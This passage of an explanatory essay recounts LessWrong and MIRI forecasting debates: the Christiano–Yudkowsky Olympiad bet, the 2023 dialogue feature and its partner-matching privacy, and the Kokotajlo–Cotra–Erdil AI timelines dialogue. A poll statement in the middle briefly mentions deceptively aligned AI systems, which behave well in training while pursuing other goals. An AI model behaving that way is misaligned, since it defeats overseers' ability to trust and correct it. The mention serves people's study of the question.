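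Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Take a reader who at first thinks it equally likely that either man's model of AI progress is the better one, and who treats the two forecasts as what those models predict. Using 16 and 8 percent exactly, the probability that Yudkowsky's model is the better one becomes

(0.16 × 0.5) / (0.16 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5) = 0.67.

Christiano described the same thing in advance as one bit of credit, or a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the reader would have moved only to 52 percent in Christiano's favour, because both men had thought that outcome more likely. It would take five independent wins of this size to move the reader from even odds to 97 percent. Christiano said he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets for this reason. He also invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number to claim more credit. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated the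 forecast as exactly 16 percent.

Even 67 percent probably overstates what the bet shows about takeoff. Christiano agreed with a critic that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking more than it compared their theories, and he moved his suggested reweighting into a footnote. The critic would have multiplied the odds by about 1.05, which moves a reader who started at 50 percent to 51 percent. Yudkowsky got his forecast by doubling a figure from Metaculus, not from his views on takeoff, which supports the critic.

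Christiano said that if an AI won a gold medal, his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would perhaps rise from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. His reason was that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the steady scaling of existing methods does. He said he would change his probabilities somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

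By Christiano's own account, the bet said little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for it. Google DeepMind had also reached a silver-medal score in July 2024. Christiano had given bronze or silver a chance of maybe 20 percent and had said that it would not change his mind. Silver one year and gold the next is also consistent with gradual improvement. The forecasts were specific, checkable and quantified, but only Christiano published what the result would change for him.

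### How participants and readers took the logs

Yudkowsky criticised the format in a note at the top of the first log. He had come with points to make while Ngo had come with questions, so Yudkowsky often appeared to dodge a question that he answered much later. He thought it would have gone better if both had stated their positions first, as essayists do. He also asked readers not to summarise any point as his main idea, because he talks about whatever the other person gets stuck on. He told Ngo that he would have been explaining different things if LeCun had been running effective altruism. The logs are therefore a better guide to what Ngo and Christiano doubted than to what Yudkowsky considered important.

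Readers had trouble with the logs' length and shifts of subject. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, describes one log as a conversation that "jumps between a lot of different topics", some of them about how people ought to reason in such arguments. A commenter on Christiano's Olympiad post had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Others were confused by terms that the participants took for granted. One reader asked what "consequentialist" meant in the first log. Another asked why machines that melt GPUs would be harder to align than self-driving cars, and learned that the problem was aligning the AI that designs the machines. A reviewer of the log with Tallinn pointed out that it consists of comments on summaries of a debate that the post doesn't contain, but still found it fascinating, largely for the way insiders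 talk to each other.

The participants reported learning about each other's views more often than changing their own. After the second session, Ngo said he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views on consequentialism, if not the details. Tallinn had learned a few new things, including the argument about the genome. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the open discussion that closed the series, one participant still thought Yudkowsky was overselling his way of thinking about the future, but attributed the gap between them to moderate differences in how they think and "large differences in communication style". If that is right, much of the apparent disagreement in the logs would remain however many bets they settled.

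MIRI defended publishing the logs in raw form, which it said gave readers a relatively unfiltered view of real debates, and it supplied short summaries and audio versions of most logs. It also arranged a public question session for 2 March 2022, announced in *AI views and disagreements AMA* as a way to help with "digesting the sequence". Other people turned the material into essays. Shah summarized the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, discussed the summary with Yudkowsky in the last log, and revised it for the Alignment Newsletter (2022), where Yudkowsky's case appears as a numbered list of steps. The blogger Scott Alexander retold Yudkowsky's arguments with Ngo, Cotra and Christiano in separate essays. The one on takeoff, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, starts with Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, which Alexander had followed as a newcomer to the blog.

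## The 2023 dialogue feature: editor, publication and partner matching

On 1 April 2023 the LessWrong team announced a tool called "Debates" for written conversations, and some readers took it for a joke. Ruby, a team member, had used the tool to write the announcement, which included a debate between two language models. Six months later the team opened a renamed version to everyone, then spent the following weeks helping people find someone to write with.

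### From "Debates" to dialogues

According to the "Debates" post, MIRI's 2021 chat logs inspired the tool. People could debate in private, then edit and publish the text later, or debate live while others commented. Readers could attach a comment to a particular turn, and the front page would show how many turns they had missed. The team planned to set up a few debates that it wanted to read, and perhaps let users start their own later.

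The demonstration was a debate between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude+ about AI safety via debate, a proposal to have AI systems argue with each other so that a human can judge claims too hard to check alone. Ruby told Claude+ to defend the proposal and GPT-4 to attack it. By its third answer, Claude+ had conceded much of its side, which Ruby called "kind of suspicious". More than eighteen hours after the start, the two models were exchanging wedding vows. A reader who tried other debates with GPT-4 reported that they ended with one side saying "A, nevertheless B" and the other saying "B, nevertheless A". Because Ruby had assigned the positions, the demonstration could show that the software worked but not whether it helped anyone find a crux.

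One commenter had been looking forward to the feature and was disappointed to notice the date. Another was shocked to find a "Subscribe to debate" option in a menu.

The most serious objection was to the word "debate". A commenter argued that debates split people into camps and make them want to win, and that audiences confuse winning with being right. The commenter thought an ordinary comment thread seemed better for anything worth debating. Someone replied that the feature was supposed to reduce these problems. It was for conversations that people had agreed to in advance, and readers would not vote on individual turns, so that it didn't become a popularity contest. This person also wanted a better word than "debate" and was "sold" on "dialogue" when it came up. Another commenter added that people can easily hold a debate inside a dialogue, while the reverse is less natural.

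The objector then agreed that the complaint had been more about the framing than the mechanism, but still wanted the name changed. The exchange is a good example of a comment thread working well, since two people with different worries found a change that satisfied both.

One reader defended competition, arguing that people search hard for evidence when they treat an argument as a game, and wanted the sides assigned at random so that nobody became too invested in winning. Random assignment might produce a fuller list of arguments, but it would rule out double crux, which depends on people reporting what would change their own minds.

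### Writing and publishing a dialogue

LessWrong opened the feature to all users in October 2023 with the post *Announcing Dialogues*, no later than the 12th, when a comment on the EA Forum linked to it. To start a dialogue, a user clicked "New Dialogue", gave it a title and named the people to invite. Invitees received a notification and found the dialogue among their drafts. The team asked users to invite people only with their consent.

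The team took the idea for the editor from Google Docs. Everyone writes on the same page and sees the others' text as they type it, whereas in a chat program such as Discord, people see a message only after it is sent. A participant can start answering a paragraph before it is finished, as long as they let the other person submit first. The team compared this to a conversation in which people interrupt each other, except that the person interrupted still gets to finish. This may also save work, since a participant can point out a misunderstanding before the other person has written three paragraphs based on it.

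Participants can change their own words freely. If they change or cut a partner's words, the editor turns the change into a suggestion, which the partner accepts or rejects. AI Impacts had to seek permission for its 2019 interviews after holding them, but people in a dialogue know from the start that they may publish it.

Participants can also edit the dialogue afterwards. *Announcing Dialogues* suggested cutting remarks like "I've got dinner soon" at the end. Two participants can also agree to remove an argument that went badly, and a reader could easily miss the cut.

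Habryka advised people to think of a topic they were curious about, then of someone they would enjoy discussing it with, and to ask that person privately. He suggested proposing a conversation they could publish, because many people would not think a long private one worth the effort. They might begin by summarising an old disagreement with someone they knew well, or by asking questions of someone they knew less well. Dialogues could be asynchronous, but Habryka's best experiences had been with synchronous ones, in which people responded more to each other's uncertainties and confusions. He also used the editor for conversations he never meant to publish.

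Participants who followed his advice to publish after three or four substantial exchanges could keep adding replies, and could find out whether readers liked the dialogue before spending more time on it. Readers could subscribe to new replies, and each new reply returned the dialogue to a "recent dialogues" section on the front page.

Publishing a dialogue early can help or hinder the search for cruxes. Finding a double crux can take hours, so a dialogue published after four exchanges will probably contain only two positions and some questions about them. Readers may then point out a crux that the participants missed. But they may also vote for whatever they already agree with, which gives the participants a reason to seek their approval.

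The team had run only about ten dialogues when it wrote its advice on etiquette. It recommended opening with a position or questions, which is close to what Yudkowsky wished he and Ngo had done in 2021. It said participants could pause to ask whether the other person wanted time to think or was ready to change the subject. In asynchronous dialogues, it advised against leaving a partner waiting more than a day without saying when to expect a reply, or that one no longer wanted to continue.

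*Announcing Dialogues* linked to five examples, the largest of which was a six-person conversation about one researcher's time working with MIRI. All five included somebody from the LessWrong team, and three were entirely between team members. These participants already worked together, so they had not needed help finding a partner.

### Finding a partner

The team first offered a comment thread under the announcement, where it asked users to set a timer for two to five minutes, write down questions they would like to discuss, and wait for private messages. One user wanted to talk to somebody who put the chance of human extinction below 50 percent, supposing that someone developed superhuman AGI within the next 50 years. Another offered five to ten hours to people who had written well-regarded posts, listed the basic case for AI risk among several topics, and received at least one invitation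 in the thread. Several people volunteered to interview others or act as facilitators. Anyone who didn't want to post their questions publicly could fill in a form that only the team would read, and the team would introduce two people if they seemed a good fit.

*Online Dialogues Party* (2023) then invited everyone on LessWrong to meet on Sunday 5 November, from noon to 4 p.m. Pacific time, in Gather.Town, a virtual space where people video chat with whoever is near them on a map. Participants would think up topics together, then pair off and write dialogues. There were prizes for the spookiest, most beautiful and "least wrong" dialogues, and for the first one published. The organiser had recently held a similar event in person, where 10 to 15 people produced six dialogues. A post about the Kelly criterion, a rule for deciding how much to bet, was published at 3:26 p.m. on the day of the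 online party and links to the invitation, so it was probably written at the party. One user asked for an earlier start next time because the party was late in their time zone, a difficulty for any live dialogue on an international site.

Two days after the party, Ben Pace posted a poll, *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement* (2023). Users marked whether they agreed with each statement, and separately upvoted the statements they wanted to read dialogues about. They could also add their own. A statement with many upvotes and evenly divided opinions was a promising topic, and because the poll showed users' names, readers could see who might take each side.

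The statements varied widely in precision. One was that "agent" is an incoherent concept. A more precise one was that ambitious mechanistic interpretability research was quite unlikely to be able to confidently assess, within ten years, whether AI systems are deceptively aligned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal workings, and deceptively aligned systems behave well in training while pursuing other goals. Footnotes defined "quite unlikely" as a chance of failure above 90 percent, and "confidently assess" as a likelihood ratio of 10, meaning evidence that would multiply the odds by ten.

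That statement is specific and quantified, and people could at least partly check it in 2033. But disagreeing with it does not show that it matters to someone's other views. A person might think interpretability will succeed and still work on something else for unrelated reasons. The poll could reveal disagreements, but two people then had to talk to find out whether any disagreement was a crux.

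Several numerical statements put the chance that effective altruism had been net negative for the world above a threshold, such as 20, 50 or 80 percent. A commenter who put the chance at about 52 percent would have preferred a threshold of 60, and wanted to be able to attach a short comment to a vote. With a threshold of 50, this commenter would have voted the same way as someone who was nearly certain. Another commenter pointed out that early options collect more votes because more people see them, and asked Pace to gather all the statements before voting began in any future poll. This commenter also found it hard not to be influenced by others' votes.

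On 16 November the team released dialogue matching. Its lead developer, who posts as Bird Concept, described it in *New LessWrong feature* (2023). Users looked through a list of other people and privately checked those they might like to have a dialogue with. The site told two people about a match only if they had both checked each other. To help users choose, the page showed the people whose writing the user had upvoted most over the past 18 months, how often the user had agreed or disagreed with them, which topics they commented on most, and which of their posts the user had read most recently.

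After a match, both people filled in a short form about topics and format. The site then opened a dialogue for them with a summary of their answers and suggestions about what to do next. Most of the suggested topics came from Pace's poll.

Bird Concept wanted to match people for conversations automatically, as a good host does at a party. A retreat organiser had told him that small hallway conversations are usually more valuable than the big talks, and Lightcone had designed its conference venue with many small spaces for them. He suspected that many important conversations failed to happen only because nobody had arranged them. He also hoped that each new dialogue would give the site more data for suggesting the next one.

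He thought it worth looking for users whom someone tends to upvote but disagree with. They seem like good partners for finding cruxes, since the two have something to disagree about and enough respect to make the conversation worthwhile. However, a list of the people a user upvotes most also tends to include well-known authors. One commenter said they would never message any of their top matches, who all knew much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from alignment research.

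Other users had no particular partner in mind. One would happily accept an invitation from almost anyone with a topic, but was reluctant to select people without having a topic to offer them. This user proposed two levels of interest, with a match whenever both people were interested and at least one was enthusiastic. Another user in the same situation supported the idea.

Another commenter asked why the page started with people rather than topics. They proposed that users make their topics public, that the page rank topics by interest, and that users pick a topic before choosing a partner. Pace's poll already did much of this by hand. The matching feature used the poll's results only after two people had chosen each other, so someone who cared about one question and didn't mind who they discussed it with had to go back to the poll.

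### What a match page reveals

Private checks only work if people can't guess who has checked them. The team considered showing users some recently active people who had already checked them, because this would lead to more matches. It tentatively decided this was acceptable if seeing a name on the page raised the odds that the person had checked the viewer by no more than about a factor of five. The team had sketched algorithms for this but had not built the algorithm or the display.

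Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a certain person has checked them. The odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A 5:1 update makes them 5 to 49, so the probability becomes

5 / (5 + 49) = 0.093,

or about 9 percent. The viewer knows more than before, but the person can still plausibly deny it. The limit gives less protection against someone who is already suspicious, because the same update turns 50 percent into 83.

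A simple way to stay within the limit would be to show everyone who has checked the viewer, along with a random fifth of those who have not. If 20 people out of 1,000 have checked, the page shows those 20 and about 196 others, so those who have checked are again about 9 percent of the names. The random choice has to stay fixed, because if the page chose a new fifth whenever it loaded, the people who had checked would appear every time and most of the others would soon drop out. Seeing a name three times in a row would multiply the odds that the person had checked by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, raising the probability from 2 percent to 72 percent. The team had thought of this and wanted an algorithm that would be stable under repeated refreshing. The simple version would also reveal that anyone missing from the page had not checked the viewer. Leaving out some of the people who had checked would fix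 this.

A user soon reported that the released version of the feature leaked information about who had expressed interest. The site had notified this user that someone new was interested in a dialogue with them. On the matching page, only one person in their list of most upvoted users was marked as recently active. The user voted so rarely that the list contained everyone they had voted for, so the interested person was either the one marked or somebody they had never interacted with. They considered this far more than a 5:1 update. They added that a determined user could write a script to load the page every minute and compare the times of the notifications with the changes in the list.

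The team replied that notifications went out only once a week, so timing them would probably not work. It also said that checking a user did not affect where a person was sorted on the page, so the interested person might well be someone the user had hardly voted for.

How good this answer is depends on how likely other people were to check that user. Let q be the probability that someone other than the marked person checked the user in time for the notification. If the marked person checked the user, the site was certain to send a notification; otherwise, it sent one with probability q. The notification therefore multiplies the odds that the marked person had checked by 1/q, which stays within the 5:1 limit only if q is at least 20 percent. This may well hold for a popular author. For somebody who is seldom active, q might be 5 percent, and the notification would then multiply the odds by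 20, raising a suspicion of 2 percent to 29 percent. Weekly notifications help because they give more people time to check the user before each one goes out. But the user had complained about how much uncertainty there was, and the team explained only that there was some.

Another commenter objected to the team's practice of deciding case by case how much private data a feature could reveal. The commenter listed research in which people had extracted private information from data that looked safe, including a paper on identifying Netflix customers in anonymous film ratings. The commenter argued that people who rely on their own judgment of what is safe will eventually make a mistake, so the site should use only public data and data that users have agreed to share.

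The team answered that people could discover at most who had checked them, and that a small team with more urgent work should not spend time protecting that information from a skilled attacker. It also said that it chose software libraries case by case, even though they sometimes have security flaws. The commenter replied that a website can avoid revealing private data, whereas it can't avoid using libraries. The commenter also agreed that the harm in this case was probably small, so the remaining disagreement was about future policy.

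As a compromise, one user suggested an optional setting that would let people see when that user had checked them. The team said this would be easy to build and asked others to upvote the comment if they wanted it. Another user thought keeping checks private was a mistake. This user might hesitate to write to someone directly only for fear of annoying them with a notification, and matching still sent one, but without saying who was interested or why.

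### Other criticisms, and a more ambitious design

Several commenters on *Announcing Dialogues* thought that the editor should arrange conversations as a tree rather than a single sequence of turns. In a single sequence, if one person makes four points, the other must answer all four at growing length, or summarise some and drop the rest. In a tree, the two could discuss each point in its own branch until they found the source of their disagreement, and readers could skip to the branch they cared about. LessWrong's comment threads already have this structure, so in this respect a dialogue offered less than the comments beneath it. One commenter said that a dialogue was much like talking on Discord with the intention of publishing later.

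One commenter pointed out that trees have a problem too, since people often want to answer several branches with one reply, and doubted that anyone had designed a better interface for that than a flat thread with free quoting. The person who had proposed the tree agreed that most points would not need branches and that a few in a whole conversation might be enough. Two people taking turns seldom lose track of who is answering whom, the way participants in the 2019 Facebook thread did. They are more likely to lose a point because neither of them returns to it.

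Another criticism was that dialogues earned too little karma for the effort they took, compared with comments. The commenter who raised it suggested letting readers vote on each reply. This would also help readers find the best parts, but it would have brought back the popularity contest that the "Debates" discussion had hoped to avoid. A participant in several dialogues replied that posts in general earned too little compared with comments, and that dialogues had taken them much less time than almost any of their posts. The critic looked at those dialogues, found that they had more karma than the ones they had seen before, and withdrew part of the complaint. They still suspected that arguing came unusually easily to the other person. The critic needed a long time to work out which beliefs fitted someone else's words.

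When the LessWrong team curates a post, it selects the post and emails it to more than 10,000 people, but these emails displayed dialogues incorrectly. The team therefore had to wait two or three days to curate a dialogue about whether people worried about AI should engage in public advocacy. Meanwhile, a team member suggested adding highlights at the beginning or takeaways at the end.

Five months before the launch, *Better debates* (tsvibt, 2023) proposed a much more elaborate way for people to argue, in a list of ideas that tsvibt called armchair speculation. In tsvibt's view, debaters talk past each other, spend time on claims that aren't cruxes, and cite statistics that nobody present can check. Under the proposal, the same two people would have several conversations, so that each could collect data or reconsider in between. The debaters would bring seconds, people who already know their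 view and can look things up for them or step in to make a point.

tsvibt would also add two kinds of helper. Technical facilitators would check simple facts, draw a map of the argument and keep a list of the cruxes and double cruxes that the debaters had stated. Discourse facilitators would ask the debaters to paraphrase each other, notice when somebody was avoiding a question, and ask whether the claim under discussion was a crux for either of them. Sometimes they would set an "Ideological Turing Test", in which a debater tries to state the other's view well enough to pass for someone who holds it.

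The dialogue feature provided some of what tsvibt wanted. Participants could return to a dialogue after days of research, write as freely as they liked, and invite a third person as facilitator. The launch announcement doesn't describe a way to map an argument, record a crux or attach a probability to a claim. The editor made it easier to have a conversation, but it was up to the participants to make their disagreement specific, shared, checkable and quantified. People can do much of this without special software, as Soares and Ngo did in 2021. But someone has to take on the work, and two people who meet through a matching page have no reason to expect that either of them will.

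One commenter on *Better debates* warned that in a spoken debate without fixed turns, the more forceful speaker tends to dominate. Another thought a moderator could prevent this, and a third thought some of the problems would disappear in asynchronous writing. Someone else proposed that two people each write a statement of up to 10,000 words and exchange them simultaneously. Each then takes a day to fix the weaknesses exposed by the exchange and attack the other's statement. They repeat this until neither wants to change anything, then publish the final versions side by side. The participants would be trying to convince the public rather than each other, and would drop any argument they knew the other could easily refute. Readers would get two strong essays but wouldn't see the failed arguments, which in a dialogue often reveal why two people disagree.

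tsvibt recommended testing such methods first on concrete questions with plenty of data, such as whether to take a particular dietary supplement, and turning to AI policy only once they had proved useful there. LessWrong's users went straight to AI.

### The EA Forum's version

The EA Forum added the feature on 21 November 2023, using the software LessWrong had built. Its announcement, *New Forum feature* (2023), tied the launch to Donation Debate Week, which ran until 28 November and prepared users for a vote on where to donate. Users could look for a partner in the comments, and the team supplied opening lines. One was a claim about the best global health charity followed by "Change my mind!" Another was a request for help clarifying cruxes about whether AI safety should be someone's top cause. These lines gave a potential partner a position or a question to respond to, whereas LessWrong's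 matching page began with a list of names.

The instructions also explain parts of the editor that LessWrong's announcement left out. Each participant writes in a box with their name on it and clicks a button to move the text into the dialogue above. They can drag their own turns to a different place and suggest moving a partner's, so the order on the page may differ from the order in which people wrote. Participants can't edit a partner's words without consent, but any of them can publish the finished dialogue, so they have to trust each other not to publish it against their wishes.

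The EA Forum's team warned that the feature might have bugs and that they might remove it if few people used it. The thread for finding partners drew at least one offer, from a user who wanted to debate patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now to give it away later.

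## The November 2023 dialogue on AI timelines

tsvibt had wanted debates to have facilitators who would ask whether a claim was really a crux for anyone. Oliver Habryka took on that job in November 2023, when he invited three forecasters to spend three hours writing a dialogue about how soon AI will transform the world. Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, and Ege Erdil at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. According to Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, each had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the question, and their answers still differed by decades.

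### The question and the three medians

Habryka asked in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Kokotajlo thus gave even odds that AI would have this ability by late 2027. The question was about what AI could do, and employers might take years longer to replace workers. All three were forecasting the same event, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky could not agree in 2021 on what a slow takeoff was.

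A second question was when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Erdil's median was 2177. He was generally sceptical of arguments with wild conclusions, because people can tell a compelling story both for and against such a conclusion. Kokotajlo thought this scepticism was a poor guide compared with models and debates. But he did not know how to make progress on the disagreement, which was one of their deepest, and after a few turns he suggested talking about jobs instead. Erdil agreed.

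Under the LessWrong copy of *AI Timelines*, a commenter put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1 percent. The commenter said that such a rise would require ten doublings and that the fastest doubling had taken 18 years. Kokotajlo replied that nobody expected an economy like the present one to grow that fast. He was thinking of a million superintelligent AIs directing a nation-state and designing an economy that could.

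### Whether computing power is enough

Habryka began by asking the participants to guess which of their own beliefs the others most disagreed with. Kokotajlo chose his estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI, which was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. Part of the difference came from the hypothesis that AI needs much more training on tasks with slow feedback. Someone balancing a broom gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months. Kokotajlo expected short tasks to provide nearly all the training, with perhaps one example of a task lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) for every million short ones.

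Cotra replied that she now largely agreed. In 2020 she had treated training on short tasks as one possibility among several, but by 2023 it was her default. Someone writing an essay in response to her published forecast could have argued at length against a position she no longer held.

Erdil disagreed in a different way. When Habryka asked him to outline his thinking, he gave a 50 percent chance that in 30 years he would think models like Tom Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. Davidson's model forecasts AI progress from computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contribution to research. Erdil would roughly agree with Cotra if such models were right, but if they were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected it to take much longer.

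The probability formula for cruxes shows how much depends on that 50 percent. Suppose, as an invented figure, that Erdil would give automation within 40 years an 85 percent chance if the models were right. His median of 40 years then implies a chance of 15 percent if they were wrong, because

0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5.

A person who accepted both conditional figures but gave the models 90 percent weight would put the chance of automation within 40 years at 78 percent.

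Cotra argued that the compute-based approach deserved more weight. She said that almost everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would become interesting had used it, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec. Erdil, who knew Moravec's work only second-hand, recalled a 1988 prediction of brain-like performance by about 2010. If it came true in 2037 instead, Moravec would have been wrong by a factor of about two. Erdil still wouldn't go far above 50 percent, because he wasn't confident he had found every relevant consideration. He had once overlooked one in Cotra's report that might have mattered.

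### What language models could not yet do

Cotra expected transformative AI later than Kokotajlo did, mainly because she thought language models were bad at learning new things from a few examples. In one demonstration, GPT-3 saw some English sentences with French translations and then translated another. Cotra was unimpressed because GPT-3 already knew both languages and had only worked out that the task was translation. Humans, by contrast, can run companies with brains that evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah. Cotra thought overcoming this weakness would take larger models or more tinkering, but she did not think it would prevent transformative AI.

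Cotra was also surprised by how few good products companies had built on language models. The products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. Kokotajlo conceded the point. He had assumed that at least one lab would eagerly take a fast route to AGI if one existed, and he had underrated the "schlep", the tedious work of making things function. But he thought the schlep added only a few years, so it wasn't the main source of their disagreement. On the rest, he felt that they agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought that was basically right.

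Erdil mentioned reports that GPT-4 could not play tic-tac-toe. Habryka asked whether the version that could see images did better. Erdil replied that a stranger on Twitter had said it did not, but that he had not checked this himself. Several readers then tested GPT-4. One posted a game in which it played well, another tried for about an hour to get it to play optimally and failed, and a third beat it in three turns.

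### AI research and the limits of spending

Kokotajlo's strongest argument for short timelines was that AI only has to become good at AI research. GPT-4 could already code quite well, and he didn't believe it would take ten years and 10,000 times more training to turn it into a remote engineer who thinks ten times as fast as a person.

Habryka doubted that more engineers would help much if most progress came from computing power. Kokotajlo answered that roughly half of progress had come from better algorithms, and that his part of OpenAI could improve those about ten times faster with an AI engineer. He said he would change his mind if he still thought AGI needed a model the size of the human brain, with 100 trillion parameters, because he would expect the AI engineers to use up the easy improvements and then wait for bigger computers. Cotra replied that ten times is a lot, and that labs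 would first need time to learn how to use a system resembling an engineer.

Habryka then asked, as a possible crux, how likely AGI was before the "compute overhang" ended. The overhang meant that companies in 2023 could still greatly enlarge their training runs just by spending more on available chips. Within a few years, further growth would require new data centres and chip factories. Cotra put the chance of automating 99 percent of remote jobs by then at about 25 percent, while Kokotajlo thought AGI more likely than not. However, he said that the answer to Habryka's question followed from the cruxes they were already discussing, so it would not explain their disagreement.

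Cotra pointed out that it is hard to argue about whether a probability is 25 or 50 percent. She called the difference one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere. Moving from 25 to 50 percent actually triples the odds, which takes about 1.6 bits, but that is still a very small amount of evidence to locate in a three-hour conversation.

### Adding years or multiplying them

Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left too little room for Hofstadter's law, a joke that things take longer than expected even when you allow for the law. Erdil thought the same of Cotra's. Kokotajlo asked whether their main disagreement was that the other two multiplied their estimates to allow for delays, whereas he added about three years, and Erdil said yes.

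Kokotajlo argued in his defence that the law applies to plans, because people imagining a series of steps forget some of them. He contrasted this with a steady trend, such as the price of solar power, whose slope nobody halves to be safe. His own short scenario was a plan, so he had already doubled it, giving 2027 when he could easily imagine AGI in 2025. He was open to adding a few more years but found adding 15 very implausible. Cotra and Erdil could have objected that assuming a trend will continue as far as AGI is itself a prediction that can go wrong, which is why Erdil gave the models only 50 percent.

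### A video game and a six-stage scenario

Kokotajlo asked Erdil to describe the future he considered typical. Erdil expected training runs to become difficult to scale up after 5 to 10 years. He thought a single lab might earn $30 billion a year in 10 years, and AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five, but the AI industry would resemble the technology industry of 2023. Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering would take 30 years after 2030 instead of 3 or 300. Erdil answered that 40 years was only his median, that he gave a one-in-three chance to more than 75, and that these were the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. Kokotajlo had also asked for a coding task that would change Erdil's forecast if AI could do it by 2025, but Erdil didn't name one.

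Cotra made more progress by proposing a concrete test. Developers would train an AI on platform games, adventures and visual novels, then show it a first-person shooter, a kind of game it had never seen. She asked whether Erdil would change his view if such an AI played decently after the equivalent of an hour in 2025. He said he would probably move substantially towards her view. Cotra would also move towards Kokotajlo's.

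Habryka assumed that Cotra expected to see this within a few years, and was surprised to learn that she leaned towards no. She expected the first AI engineers to have an instinct for code without much general ability to learn, much as grizzly bears are born with an instinct for catching salmon. The video game was a crux for both Cotra and Erdil but not a double crux, because they agreed that such learning was unlikely soon. Cotra thought specialised AI could still greatly speed up research without it, but Erdil doubted this. Habryka wrote in the introduction that such learning would change all the participants' views, but according to the closing summary, which all three approved, Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux.

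For the last exercise Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in six stages and asked everyone for their probability of AGI by 2027 after each.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Third quarter of 2024: a popular assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
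| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games decently on its first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Third quarter of 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and lab researchers are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does basically all the research at its own lab | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Third quarter of 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When these figures are converted to odds, Kokotajlo's rise about 9-fold between the start and stage 4, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's 7-fold, so they treated the same events as similarly strong evidence and differed mainly in their starting estimates. At stage 5 Kokotajlo's and Cotra's odds roughly double, but Erdil's rise 44-fold. Cotra asked why and learned that Erdil had imagined an AI running the whole lab. If it did only the research, his estimate would be far below 95 percent and he might not update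 at all. The gap came mostly from one ambiguous sentence, and the participants took a few turns to discover this.

### How sharp the cruxes were

Scoring the cruxes as specific, shared, checkable or quantified takes some judgement. The last row lists a possible bet that Kokotajlo described in the comments after discussing it with Erdil over dinner.

| Candidate crux | Specific | Shared | Checkable | Quantified |
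|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-based models capture most of what matters | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Weak learning from examples adds many years | No | No | Partly | No |
| AGI arrives before the compute overhang ends | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasters should multiply, not add, to allow for delays | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| An AI learns an unfamiliar kind of game in an hour | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
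| Stage 4 of the scenario happens | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI can do the work of Kokotajlo's engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None passes all four tests. The participants gave exact numbers for the vague scenario but none for the video game, which was much more precise. Erdil warned at the time that the stages would be hard to judge. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the exercise was worthwhile, and offered to improve the scenario, which he had written in a hurry.

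The bet was about whether AI could do machine learning experiments for Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code but had many ideas for them. He thought AI would probably be able to build and run most of them within four years, while Erdil thought it probably would not within 15. Kokotajlo asked Erdil to confirm that Erdil would move towards his view if it happened within four years, and that he would move towards Erdil's if it didn't. To make the bet precise, they only needed to replace each "probably" with a number or say how far they would move.

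### The record to late 2026

Erdil's two most definite expectations came true early. The Olympiad gold came less than two years after the dialogue, where he had suggested perhaps five. The Business Times (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported in August that OpenAI's annual revenue rate was above the $30 billion he had suggested for about 2033. Both results show that he underestimated the speed of progress, though an industry can earn that much without being able to replace 99 percent of remote workers.

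The evidence on the length of tasks that AI can do favours Kokotajlo. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates a model's "time horizon" as the length at which it succeeds half the time. When the time horizon was 40 minutes and doubling about every 200 days, Kokotajlo suggested that AI might do a day's autonomous research as well as a professional in four years. At that rate, the horizon would have reached eight hours in about two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024, and by May 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest its tasks can measure. But as Kokotajlo noted, succeeding half the time at tasks of a given length is different from doing them as well as a person.

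A reader pointed to SIMA, an agent that DeepMind tested in 3D virtual environments, but the video-game sign is hard to judge because it depends on what an AI saw in training as well as how it plays. A participant had raised the same problem about stage 3, asking how far the new games were from the old ones if the distance from savannah to boardroom counted as 100. Another reader argued that using an architecture designed for translation to understand images was already a comparable transfer.

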